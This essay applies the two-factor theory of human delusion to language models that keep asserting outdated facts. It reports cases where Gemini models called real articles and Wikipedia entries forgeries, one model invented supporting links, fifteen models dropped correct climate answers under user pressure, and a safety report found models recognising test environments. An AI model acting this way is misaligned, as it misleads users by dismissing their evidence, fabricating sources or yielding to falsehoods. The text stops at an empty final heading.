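# Evidence-resistant false beliefs in language models and the two-factor account of delusion

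## The two-factor account of delusion and the language models it is applied to

In November 2025 a user told Google's language model Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, and the model replied that it was still 2024. The user supplied articles and images from 2025 as proof, and the model dismissed them as fakes.

In that exchange, the model gave an out-of-date answer and kept to it despite evidence that should have changed it. Psychologists who study delusions use a theory that makes a similar distinction. According to this two-factor account, a delusion needs one fault that suggests the false idea and another that prevents its rejection. Robyn Langdon and Max Coltheart set out the theory in 2000, and Martin Davies extended it with them and Nora Breen in 2001. It grew out of work on people with brain damage, and most of the evidence for and against it still comes from such patients.

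A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, many billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually as the program processes an enormous body of text. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. If a question comes with no relevant text, the model's answer comes from the weights alone. Such an answer is a stored claim ("parametric knowledge" in the technical literature). The training text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the weights hold little or nothing about later events. Newer information has to arrive through the context, which is the text the model receives at the time of use, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. In retrieval, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the context. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights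 through further, usually shorter, training on chosen texts. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes in making each prediction. One tool for this is a probe, a small statistical classifier that learns to tell from those numbers whether, for example, a statement is true.

An evidence-resistant false belief is a false claim that a model keeps asserting and using after adequate evidence against it appears in its context. "Belief" here refers to this pattern of behaviour and does not imply that models have experiences.

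### What counts as a delusion

The diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person firmly holds despite obvious proof to the contrary. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay, in *Delusional Belief* (2011), dispute nearly every clause of this definition. A husband's delusional jealousy is still a delusion if his wife turns out to be unfaithful. Some delusions concern the patient's own thoughts rather than external reality. And many patients waver between avowing the belief and doubting it. They argue that clinicians actually look for implausibility, unwarranted certainty, and resistance to counter-argument and counter-evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), the manual's fifth edition also moved in that direction. Its section on schizophrenia drops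 the word "false" and describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the light of conflicting evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether delusions are beliefs. People who say that an impostor has replaced their spouse seldom look for the missing spouse, and the philosopher Gregory Currie has proposed that such patients mistake something they imagine for a belief. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay still call delusions beliefs. They point out that action depends on motives as well as beliefs, that brain damage often disturbs motives, and that a patient may realize that acting on the delusion would lead to hospitalization.

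The two-factor account covers monothematic delusions, where a person has one delusional belief, or a few on one theme, and otherwise thinks normally. It does not yet cover polythematic delusions, which span unrelated subjects. The mathematician John Nash, for example, said that he would become Emperor of Antarctica and also that he was the left foot of God on Earth.

The two-factor account separately explains what brought a monothematic delusion to mind and why the patient accepted it despite so much evidence against it. The psychiatrist E. E. Southard drew this distinction in 1912, when he wrote that one may "interpret data falsely" but may also "receive false data for interpretation". McKay (2019) places this remark at the head of a defence of the theory, *Measles, Magic and Misidentifications*. Factor one supplies the content of the delusion, so it must differ from one delusion to the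 next. Factor two explains why the patient accepts that content, and on the theory it is always damage to whatever process normally evaluates candidate beliefs and rejects the bad ones.

### The Capgras delusion

The best-studied example is the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a close relative, usually a spouse. The patient agrees that the supposed impostor looks just like the relative.

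Seeing a familiar face normally has two effects. The viewer recognizes the person, and the autonomic nervous system reacts, briefly making the skin conduct electricity better. The second effect can occur without the first. Some people with prosopagnosia, who cannot say whose face they are looking at, still have larger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. In 1990, Ellis and Young suggested that Capgras delusion is the reverse, with recognition intact and the emotional response missing. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* calls this a sort of "inverse prosopagnosia". According to the history in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, Ellis's group predicted the missing response before confirming it, which makes the result harder to dismiss as an explanation fitted to the data afterwards.

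In 1997, Ellis, Young, Quayle and de Pauw published the confirming experiment, which measured skin conductance while people looked at famous and unknown faces. Healthy volunteers and psychiatric patients whose delusions had nothing to do with identity responded more to the famous faces. Five patients with Capgras delusion responded no more to famous faces than to unknown ones. Yet they could name every famous face, so their face recognition was intact, and they showed no general lack of autonomic reactivity. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the connection between the two systems had failed. In 2007, Brighetti and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of the patient's own family, the people the delusion is about.

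Coltheart, Langdon and McKay describe the step from a missing skin response to the thought "this is not my wife" as abductive inference, or inference to the best explanation, and take its form from the philosopher C. S. Peirce. Someone observes a surprising fact. If some proposition were true, the fact would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that the proposition is true. A man expects a response on seeing his wife and gets none; if the woman were a stranger, he should expect no response. The inference is legitimate in this narrow sense, however bizarre its conclusion, because it only produces candidates for belief. Plausibility matters afterwards, when the candidate is evaluated. The patient is probably unaware of this whole process. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2009), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, argue that nobody is conscious of an autonomic response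 failing to occur, and that the first thing the patient is aware of is the thought that this woman is someone else.

So far, one fault is enough to explain the delusion. The case for a second rests on four patients examined by Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995) in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*. They had damage on both sides to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobes, which is low down and near the midline. They recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not distinguish those faces from unfamiliar ones. This is the Capgras pattern, yet they did not have the delusion. Tranel told Coltheart in 2008 that the patients still correctly identified their spouses and other family members.

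If a missing response were enough to produce the delusion, these four ventromedial patients should have had it. Two-factor theorists conclude that the missing response is necessary but not sufficient, and that Capgras patients also have a failure of belief evaluation, which the ventromedial patients do not. The missing response could instead be a coincidence, but that is hard to accept because it fits what Capgras patients say so well. The two-factor argument is based on a dissociation, which is evidence that two processes are separate because one can be damaged while the other is unchanged.

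Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton collected similar contrasts for other delusions.

| Delusion | What the patient has to explain (factor one) | People in the same position without the delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capgras ("that is not my wife") | Familiar faces bring no autonomic response | Patients with ventromedial frontal damage |
| Frégoli ("people I know are following me in disguise") | Strangers' faces bring a strong autonomic response (conjecture) | A patient to whom strangers seemed highly familiar |
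| Cotard ("I am dead") | Nothing brings an autonomic response (conjecture) | Patients with pure autonomic failure |
| Mirrored-self misidentification ("the person in the mirror is not me") | Mirrors seem to be windows, or the face in the mirror fails to match the remembered one | Other patients with mirror agnosia or prosopagnosia |
| Alien control ("someone else moves my arm") | Movements no longer feel voluntary | A patient who gets no sensory feedback from movement |
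| Somatoparaphrenia ("this arm belongs to someone else") | The left arm will not move | Many patients with left-sided paralysis |

Some rows are better supported than others. When the list appeared, nobody had measured the autonomic responses in Frégoli or Cotard delusion. The paralysis row is the most convincing, because the datum is easy to verify and many people have it without disowning an arm. The table as a whole shows a dissociation in only one direction. Every case in the right-hand column has factor one without a delusion, and there are no cases of impaired belief evaluation without an abnormal datum to explain. The theory implies that people with only this impairment exist and look fairly normal, which makes them difficult to find.

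### Looking for the second factor

Two-factor theorists have looked for independent signs of the fault in belief evaluation, because a fault observable only through the delusion would be a weak explanation of it. Their main candidate is damage to the right frontal lobe. In 2007, Coltheart reviewed neuropsychological studies of deluded patients and noted how often they reported such damage. The ventromedial patients, by contrast, were thought to have damage near the midline of both frontal lobes but none in the right lateral area. This contrast led to the proposal that belief evaluation depends on some region of the right lateral prefrontal cortex. Those who proposed it call it a speculation, and individual cases provide only limited evidence. Two patients who took their own reflections for strangers, known as FE and TH, did badly on tests of right-hemisphere function and normally on tests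 of left-hemisphere function, but those tests could not show where in the right hemisphere the problem was.

An experiment with cold water is more telling. A woman known as AR had lost the use of her left arm after a right-hemisphere stroke and believed that the arm was her mother's. During a routine test of her balance system, doctors ran ice water into her left ear. She then acknowledged the arm as her own, but two hours later the delusion had returned. Brain imaging in other people shows that cold water in the left ear activates the right hemisphere, including parts of the right frontal lobe. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton conclude that AR's belief evaluation was weakened rather than destroyed, since stimulation could not revive a system that was gone. But the activation is broad, and the cold water may have changed the sensations from AR's arm as well as her handling of them.

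The theory uses the idea of a weakened evaluator to explain several features of delusion. One objection is that anyone who cannot evaluate beliefs should form odd ones on every subject, while these patients have just one. Coltheart and colleagues reply that most odd thoughts are fleeting and that even a weak evaluator can dismiss them. The missing response to a wife's face recurs every time she walks in, and only an intact evaluator can keep rejecting the belief it suggests. The same reasoning covers delusions that come and go. Family and doctors argue with the patient until the patient gives up the belief. When they stop, the abnormal datum remains without the opposing evidence, and the belief returns. A weakened evaluator would also explain how talking therapy can help with a belief that began in brain damage, because such an evaluator can still respond to strong evidence patiently presented.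 However, the idea makes the theory difficult to test, because a fault that can be as mild as the case requires will fit most patterns of recovery and relapse.

Researchers can use hypnosis to produce the factors deliberately. Barnier (2019, *Two-factor Theory of Delusions*) has used hypnotic suggestion to recreate clinical delusions in the laboratory. In 2012, she worked with Michael Connors, Coltheart and others to try to produce mirrored-self misidentification in hypnotised volunteers from its two component factors. In a companion study, the group started from mirror agnosia, the loss of knowledge about how mirrors work. Hypnosis lets an experimenter suggest the strange experience to a healthy person and see whether the strange belief follows, without the complications of a brain lesion. But it is poorly suited to separating these two factors, because a good hypnotic subject already accepts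 odd suggestions with less scrutiny than usual. A suggestion aimed at factor one may therefore also produce some of factor two.

### Two Bayesian versions of factor two

"Impaired belief evaluation" is vague, as the theory's own proponents admit. Two attempts to sharpen it start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let S be the hypothesis that the woman is a stranger, W the hypothesis that she is the patient's wife, and O the missing autonomic response. Then

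P(S | O) / P(W | O) = [P(S) / P(W)] × [P(O | S) / P(O | W)]

The left side is the odds on the stranger hypothesis after the patient has taken O into account. On the right, the first bracket is the prior odds, which compare how plausible the two hypotheses were before O, and the second bracket compares how well each hypothesis explains O.

Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton give the stranger hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 100. They suppose that a missing response has probability 0.999 if the woman is a stranger and 0.001 if she is the wife. The prior odds are 99 to 1 against the stranger hypothesis, but the missing response is 999 times more likely if the hypothesis is true, so the odds become about 10 to 1 that she is a stranger. A perfectly rational person would adopt the delusional belief given these numbers. On this version of the account, the ventromedial patients also adopt it, at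 least for a moment.

The second factor matters later, when the patient meets evidence against the delusion. Friends insist that the woman is his wife, her ring has the right initials in it, and she knows things only his wife could know. Call this evidence T and suppose, as in another of the paper's illustrations, that T has probability 0.9 if she is the wife and 0.01 if she is not. T then favours the wife by 90 to 1, which turns odds of 10 to 1 for the stranger into roughly 9 to 1 for the wife. Someone whose belief evaluation works would therefore drop the delusion. The Capgras patient keeps it because he never includes T in the calculation as something his belief must account for. He explains T away, often by inventing small differences between his wife and the "stranger".

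Someone convinced of the stranger hypothesis has a reason to find T surprising. If he is 99 per cent sure that the woman is a stranger, he should expect to hear such testimony with probability 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9, a little under 2 per cent. Once he has heard it from reliable people, that low probability is no longer a reason to reject it. On this version, factor two is the failure to accept good evidence after the belief has formed.

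McKay's *Delusional Inference* (2012) raises three difficulties. First, the prior probability of the stranger hypothesis is far too high. At 1 in 100, a man who meets his wife once a day should expect an impostor more than three times a year. If the prior is lowered to 0.00027, about one impostor a decade, and everything else stays the same, the probability of the stranger hypothesis after O is only 0.21, so a rational man would still conclude that the woman is his wife. Second, the response is still missing when the ventromedial patients hear the testimony, so they have to explain both at once. If O was strong enough to outweigh the wife's own word, it is unclear why the word of friends should outweigh O. The third difficulty, which McKay considers the most serious, is timing. A patient who cannot take in new evidence cannot take in the missing response either, so the inability would have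 to begin after the delusion has formed and before anyone has had time to argue with him. It should also leave him unable to register a change of government or of the weather, and McKay knows of no deluded patients like that.

McKay's alternative comes from a 1997 proposal by Tony Stone and Andrew Young. Healthy belief formation balances two pressures, one towards keeping existing beliefs and one towards explaining what one observes. Factor two, on this view, is a bias towards explanation, so that the patient gives too little weight to how implausible the explanation was to begin with. McKay writes the bias into Bayes' theorem with a single number x between −1 and 1. For each of n competing hypotheses h and an observation o,

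P(h | o) is proportional to [P(h) − α(P(h) − 1/n)] × [P(o | h) − β(P(o | h) − 1/n)]

where α equals x if x is positive and is otherwise zero, and β equals −x if x is negative and is otherwise zero. At x = 0 this is ordinary Bayes. As x rises towards 1 the priors flatten until every hypothesis starts level and only explanatory power counts. As x falls towards −1 the evidence loses its grip and the person simply keeps the old beliefs.

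A very small bias is enough to make the stranger hypothesis probable. With the realistic prior of 0.00027 and x = 0.02, its probability ends up at 0.91, almost exactly the value Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton had given. This happens because moving both priors 2 per cent of the way towards one half raises the prior of the stranger hypothesis from 0.00027 to about 0.0103, nearly forty times its proper value and close to the 1 in 100 that McKay had just called astonishing. The bias matters most for hypotheses that start out almost impossible, as delusional ones do. It also removes the other difficulties, since ventromedial patients never adopt the belief and it no longer matters which fault came first.

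The two versions of factor two are opposite biases, which tests could in principle tell apart. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton think the patient holds too firmly to existing beliefs, while McKay thinks the patient is too quick to believe whatever accounts for the data. In one relevant task, people watch beads drawn from a hidden jar, which holds either 85 red and 15 yellow beads or the reverse, and say when they know which jar it is. In a 1988 study by Huq, Garety and Hemsley, nearly half the deluded participants decided after one bead. McKay doubts that this shows much, although it fits the bias he proposes. Nobody told the participants how likely each jar was beforehand, so even odds are a fair assumption, and on even odds a single red bead already makes the mostly red jar 85 per cent likely. Sulik and colleagues reported in 2023 that the link between hasty decisions and delusion-like beliefs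 shrank sharply or vanished once they excluded careless participants. In 2000, Davies and Coltheart had also objected to Stone and Young's original proposal. They argued that people so ready to accept the evidence of their senses should be unusually easy to fool with visual illusions, and there is no evidence that deluded patients are.

### One factor or two

Brendan Maher, the psychologist whose work the two-factor theorists built on, thought that one factor was enough. From the 1970s onwards he argued that deluded people reason much as everyone else does, scientists included, but have an abnormal experience to explain. The standard objection to his view is based on the ventromedial patients. Philip Gerrans makes another objection that does not depend on lesions, which is that it may be reasonable to entertain a delusional hypothesis when something very strange has happened, but not to keep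 it once the counter-evidence is in.

Maher has recent defenders. In *In defense of the one-factor doxastic account*, Frankle (2021) notes that readers of fantasy easily understand characters who revise their whole picture of the world after an extraordinary event. Frankle argues that if this response is intelligible in terms of ordinary psychology, it should not be classed as irrational when a patient makes it. But a response can be intelligible without being rational, and the argument addresses how such a belief starts more than why it survives months of correction. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, challenges the frontal-lobe evidence. Damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex is a neurological abnormality, but it does not follow that the person's reasoning is psychologically abnormal, as the two-factor account requires.

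Much of this dispute is about what "factor" means. Both sides use the word for an abnormality that helps explain the delusion, not for just any cause. In 2005, McNally and Clancy studied ten people who believed that aliens had abducted them. All ten described waking up paralysed, with odd sounds and sensations and a feeling that other creatures were in the bedroom. These are symptoms of sleep paralysis, which can happen without brain damage. Most people who experience it do not conclude that aliens abducted them, so something else must distinguish those who do. If that is an ordinary difference, such as a prior interest in UFOs or a taste for unusual explanations, a one-factor theorist can accept it as a cause without counting it as a second factor. A two-factor theorist has to show that the difference is outside the normal range, which has not been easy for delusions without known brain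 damage.

The prediction-error theory is a deeper challenge to the account, because in it perception and belief are not separate stages. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its own input, and when a prediction fails, an error signal marks the event as important and prompts a revision of beliefs. Delusions arise when the signal fires inappropriately, making trivial events seem to need explaining. A single disturbance would therefore explain both the strange experience and the strange belief. Philip Corlett, a psychiatry researcher at Yale and one of the theory's main proponents, tested it with colleagues in a 2007 study. Participants learned which foods caused allergic reactions in a fictional patient, then saw outcomes that either met or violated what they had learned. The right prefrontal cortex responded strongly to violations and weakly to confirmations in healthy people,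 but the two responses did not differ significantly in patients with delusions. The difference was smaller in patients with more severe delusions. Corlett's group has also reported that a healthy volunteer developed Capgras syndrome while on the drug ketamine.

The right prefrontal cortex is also where two-factor theorists look for belief evaluation, so the imaging result does not decide between the theories. McKay tries to fit the result into the two-factor account by proposing that factor one generates an error signal and factor two amplifies it, which produces the bias towards explanation. But McKay acknowledges that if both factors work by making some piece of data stand out, either might be enough by itself when it is strong enough, and the ventromedial patients may simply have fallen short of the threshold. The contrast that originally motivated a second factor would then have a one-factor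 explanation.

Corlett (2019) attacked the contrast itself. He argued that a 1994 paper by Tranel and Damasio undermines both halves of the case. It describes the same four ventromedial patients' deficits and injuries in more detail. The patients lacked skin responses to emotionally significant stimuli in general, not just to familiar faces. This weakens the claim that they share factor one with Capgras patients, because "she is a stranger" might explain a missing response to a wife's face but would be a poor explanation for a general lack of response. Their damage also extended beyond the ventromedial region to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where factor two is supposed to reside. If that is right, these patients had damage at both sites named by the theory but had no delusion.

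*Measles, magic and misidentifications* (2019) summarises McKay's reply, which is that two-factor theorists had already dealt with the breadth of the deficits and that the point about the extra damage is overstated. Corlett (2019) granted that the reply softened some of his objections but said he had not changed his beliefs about the theory. Nie (2019), in *Challenges or misunderstandings?*, notes that McKay had mostly answered the objections about evidence but not those about the theory's logic, and defends the theory against the latter. Critics including Corlett also worry, according to Frankle, that it is difficult to show that patients without delusions have exactly the same deficit as deluded patients, and this is harder to answer. Four patients with large lesions are a narrow base for a general theory. The objection about dorsolateral damage weakens the theory's anatomical claim more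 than its two-factor structure, since belief evaluation could depend on another region, or on a network that those injuries spared. The objection about the missing responses is more serious, because without a shared factor one the Capgras contrast would not support factor two, and the argument for factor two would have to rest on the paralysis cases and the others in the table.

Some theorists have since tried to combine the views. In *Explaining delusional beliefs* (2019), Miyazono and McKay propose that the first factor is an abnormal prediction error, which gives the delusion its content, and that the second is the brain's overestimate of that error's precision, or how reliable the signal is. Both factors belong to a single mechanism, but they are different faults because the brain can give a false signal appropriately low weight or give an accurate signal too much.

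## Applying the two factors to a language model

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later Brian Barrett, an editor at *Wired*, asked several chatbots about the raid. OpenAI's ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Barrett had asked for an explanation, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

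In both this exchange and the Gemini 3 exchange two months earlier, a chatbot described an out-of-date world and told the user that they were mistaken. Only the Gemini case could involve a fault in evaluation, because Gemini 3 had the evidence in its context and ChatGPT apparently did not.

### Missing evidence and rejected evidence

The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, when Maduro was president. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), argues that the cutoff only partly explains the stale claim. When CJR's researchers asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the answers probably differed because ChatGPT searched only the second time. Searching is slow and costly,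 so an automatic routing system decides which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesperson similarly told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it.

Marcus suspects instead that OpenAI's staff patched the problem by hand, because it had gone when he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett's message. An outside observer can't distinguish a patch from a better routing decision, so CJR's comparison does not rule out his explanation. On either explanation, the model produced its original answer from its weights, without having received any news report.

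Yet ChatGPT's reply also explained why the user might be confused, mentioning "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". This sounds like explaining evidence away, which means attributing it to something other than the truth of what it seems to show. But ChatGPT had no evidence to explain except the question itself, so such language is a poor sign that a model has weighed evidence.

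In the Gemini case, the model received the evidence but rejected it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and former founding member of OpenAI, tried the model on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that, besides the articles and images, he showed it screenshots of Google search results, which it also dismissed. Karpathy's own account, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, adds that the model argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and listed the "dead giveaways". He then noticed that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model corrected itself after one search. It replied, "My internal clock was wrong," and apologised for having doubted him.

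Some cases lie between these two. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro, and reported the result on 5 January, the day of CJR's test. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture, but it presented them as speculative and rejected the premise. So at about the same time, the same product could find the evidence and either accept or discount it, possibly depending on how the question was worded.

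In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) separated these stages experimentally. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff any of the models' developers had reported, and tested models that could search for the new value. One item was the claim that Alex Chriss runs PayPal. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of the pages and confirmed the claim, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. With its normal web search, Luna answered more than half the time from the short extracts on the results page alone.

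A further test put the evidence directly in the prompt, so that the models could not avoid it. On 50 outdated claims about sport, Google's open model gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 when it had to find the relevant page among search results, and none when the same page was pasted into the prompt. It had not opened any page in those 14 cases, so it failed because it did not look at the evidence. The smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8. Only those remaining 8 may reflect a fault in evaluation, so counting every outdated answer as resistance would greatly overstate how often it occurs.

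### Current events as fiction

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often read some of it. These traces show that Karpathy's experience was not a one-off. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk collected traces from Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026, with search working. In one, the model had found 2026 news that mentioned a second Trump term, and it wrote that this "screams alternate reality or satire". In another, when answering a question about the leading language models, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real, as speculative products from a hypothetical future. The final answers were nearly always reasonable and reported the present correctly, even though the model treated the present as a scenario in its traces.

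A trace from an earlier model shows more fully how it explained the evidence away. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user told the model that the date was 3 April 2025. In the trace, the model compared this with an "internal clock" that put the date in April 2024, then listed possible reasons for the discrepancy: the user had probably made a typing error, or sincerely believed that it was 2025, or was testing the model, or had a computer set to the wrong date. The list did not include the possibility that the user was right. As another user pointed out, a language model has no clock. It can get the date only if someone supplies it or a tool looks it up.

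Another user in the thread shared a picture from a security camera, and the model objected to the year. The user played along and eventually persuaded it that the picture came from the future. The model then accepted all the evidence from 2025 but still held that the present was April 2024, which required it to believe in messages sent back through time.

Some of this suspicion has a basis. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes transcripts in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one test the simulated date was 22 November 2024, and when two timestamps differed by two hours, the model suggested "a simulation artifact" in its trace. In training, the model sometimes met situations that seemed contradictory or impossible, and in one trace it wrote "My trust in reality is fading". Because these were tests and training exercises,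 the model was often correct to guess that the setting was artificial. Google does not report whether the habit carried over to ordinary use, but if it did, that would explain why news from an unexpected year looks like a test to the model.

Forged evidence is also common outside the laboratory. After the raid on Caracas, AI-made pictures of Maduro in custody circulated online, and PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, reported that one image carried the invisible watermark of Google's image generator. A model that treated every picture of the capture as genuine would have accepted some fakes.

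### The date case in numbers

How much doubt is reasonable depends on what the model should have expected beforehand. Belief updating follows the same rule as the Capgras example:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than another. The date case needs three hypotheses, because the articles might be forgeries. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show what a reasoner who weighed the evidence perfectly would conclude from a given starting point. It is a standard for judging a language model's conclusions and isn't meant to describe how the model reaches them.

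| | It is 2025 | It is 2024 and the user is honest | It is 2024 and the evidence is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Chance of seeing such articles | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the articles | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| The same, with priors of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| The same, with the original priors but a source that is hard to fake | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

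The third row is each prior multiplied by the chance below it, which gives 0.009, 0.00094 and 0.045, with each product then divided by their sum. The articles make it very unlikely that it is 2024 and the user is honest. That hypothesis began 94 times as probable as the year being 2025, but the articles are 900 times as likely if it is 2025, so the odds end at nearly 10 to 1 in favor of 2025. The articles are just as likely under the forgery hypothesis as under the true hypothesis that it is 2025, so the odds between those two stay at 5 to 1 in favor of forgery.

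On these numbers, pasting in more articles of the same kind would not have helped Karpathy. A second batch raises the probability that the year is 2025 from 0.164 to 0.167 by eliminating what was left of the honest-user hypothesis, and further batches cannot raise it above one sixth.

The fourth row changes only the model's prior probability of a later year, before the conversation begins. People use a released model after its knowledge cutoff, often by a year or more, so a prior of 1 in 2 is more sensible than 1 in 100. With that prior, the same articles raise the probability that the year is 2025 to 0.91.

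The last row keeps the poor priors and changes the evidence. If the source is hard to fake, so that the chance of seeing it under the forgery hypothesis drops from 0.9 to 0.05, the probability of 2025 is 0.72. If the model sees this source after the articles instead of in their place, as in Karpathy's conversation, the probability is about 0.78. A user can doctor a screenshot of a search page more easily than a search that the model runs itself, so it makes sense that Gemini 3 rejected the screenshots and accepted the search, although they contained much the same information.

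A model can thus resist evidence without weighing it wrongly. A perfect reasoner with these priors would also have told Karpathy that his articles were probably fakes. In the two-factor account, the prior about the date belongs to generation, because training produced it. The prior for forgery is harder to place, because it also came from training but affects every conflict between a stored claim and a document, as an evaluator would be expected to.

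The list of "dead giveaways" fits poor weighing better than poor priors. The Wikipedia entries were real, so the features the model picked out occur in real entries. If they are as common in real entries as in forged ones, their likelihood ratio is 1 and they should not change the odds of forgery. A reasoner who wrongly treated each feature as twice as likely in a forgery would move those odds from 5:1 to 40:1 after three features. However, one conversation cannot show whether the list influenced the verdict or the model settled on forgery first and produced the list to justify it.

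The Gemini 2.5 trace also leaves one option off its list of hypotheses. This amounts to giving that option a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise, so no article or clock could have changed the result. But this reading assumes that the trace describes how the model reached its answer. Google found that 99.85 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts appeared informative about the output, and concluded that the trace is accurate when a task requires reasoning. It is less clear whether the same holds for the older model on a question it could answer without reasoning.

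### Limits of the analogy

A patient with the Capgras delusion gives too little weight to his background knowledge, whereas an outdated model gives too much weight to its own. The patient knows that impostors almost never replace wives, but a strange experience overrides this sound knowledge. The model keeps relying on background knowledge that is wrong, even when the incoming evidence is right.

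The closest human parallel to Gemini 3 comes later in the illness, when the patient explains away the testimony of friends and family. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton defend a version of factor two in which the patient fails to take in such evidence. That version therefore corresponds well to resistance in a model. McKay's version, a bias towards explanation, does not fit well because a model with that bias would accept the articles at once, and false ones just as quickly.

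That fault, over-yielding, is common. A study backed by UNESCO and University College London challenged 15 models on climate questions that they had answered accurately. All 15 eventually gave up correct answers under pressure from users, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). A theory of factor two for language models would have to allow for both yielding too much and yielding too little. McKay's formula can do this because a positive bias favours new explanations and a negative bias favours old beliefs.

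In the date case, suppose the model has the original priors and a negative bias of −0.5, which halves the weight of the evidence. The probability that it is 2024 and the user is honest is then 0.81, with 0.16 for forgery and 0.03 for 2025. A model with this fault would barely react to the articles and would have little reason to accuse anyone of forgery. A model that weighs evidence well but starts from bad priors would make that accusation. Karpathy's transcript is therefore weaker evidence of a factor-two fault than it first appears, at least if the fault is a general insensitivity to evidence.

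Resistance and over-yielding can also occur in a single reply. Before the Gemini 2.5 user stated the date, the model had described 2025 as far in the future, and the user asked what day it thought it was. The model replied, "You are absolutely right! My apologies," and then explained that April 2025 was only about a year away. It apologized as if fully corrected but kept its stored claim that 2025 was in the future, so a count of apologies would have wrongly recorded a successful correction.

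The account also assumes that one process proposes beliefs and another checks them. Some AI systems are designed this way. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions work in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. In that work, one component generates candidate targets and another assesses them, and a mismatch between the two resembles a delusion. An ordinary language model has no part that its designers assigned to checking. The same weights produce the stale claim and the response to the article that contradicts it. Training may still have created separate processes within those weights, but researchers would have to find out by experiment whether it did. Neuropsychologists at least had a starting point, because a brain injury damages some regions and spares others.

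Recovery also differs between patients and language models. A patient who gives up a delusion may relapse when other people stop arguing, but the patient's mind has changed for a time. When Gemini 3 accepted that it was 2025, its weights stayed the same and only the context of that conversation changed, so the next user who left the search tool off could expect the same dispute.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

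A sceptic could say that Gemini 3 never believed anything about the date and only continued a text in the way its training made likely. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask whether the false claim affects the model's other output. In two reported cases, the outdated year affected a task that was not about the year. The user who wrote *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* had asked the model, in Google's coding tool Antigravity, to convert a website to another format. The model offered to add links supporting some of the user's statements about a war, but the links turned out to be invented. The model explained that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. A participant in the Gemini 2.5 thread described troubleshooting a company's network while the model kept blaming a wrong date in the system.

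At other times the claim has much less effect. In jefftk's examples, the model called the news fiction in its reasoning trace but reported it as fact in its answer. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found a deeper split. They asked models for the current year and also inferred it from verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given a year in the future it should continue with "will" or "is". They took the model's present to be the first year for which the past tense is no longer the more likely choice. In instruction-trained models, both methods gave a year close to the end of the training data, so from outside each model seemed to have one belief about the date.

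The researchers could change the year a model stated far more easily than the year its verb tenses implied. They put a sentence giving the current year into the instructions of OLMo2-1B, a small open model they had trained to use such a sentence, and repeated this for 351 different years. The model then stated the right year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the instructions gave the year as 2041, for example, the model stated 2041 but kept using tenses as if it were 2024. Larger models did somewhat better. The largest Qwen3.5 model in the study stated the right year every time and matched it in tense for 53 per cent of the years.

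The claim that a model believes it is 2024 may hold for its grammar, its reasoning trace or its answers without holding for all three. Human delusions also influence behaviour unevenly. Coltheart and colleagues attribute the gap between what patients say and what they do partly to disturbed motives, but nothing similar explains why a model's tenses disagree with the date it states. Still, the human cases show that uneven influence on behaviour need not rule out belief, and that it is sensible to record which behaviours a claim influences. Researchers who deliberately implant false claims in models have developed measures of how deep this influence goes.

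### What would show a dissociation

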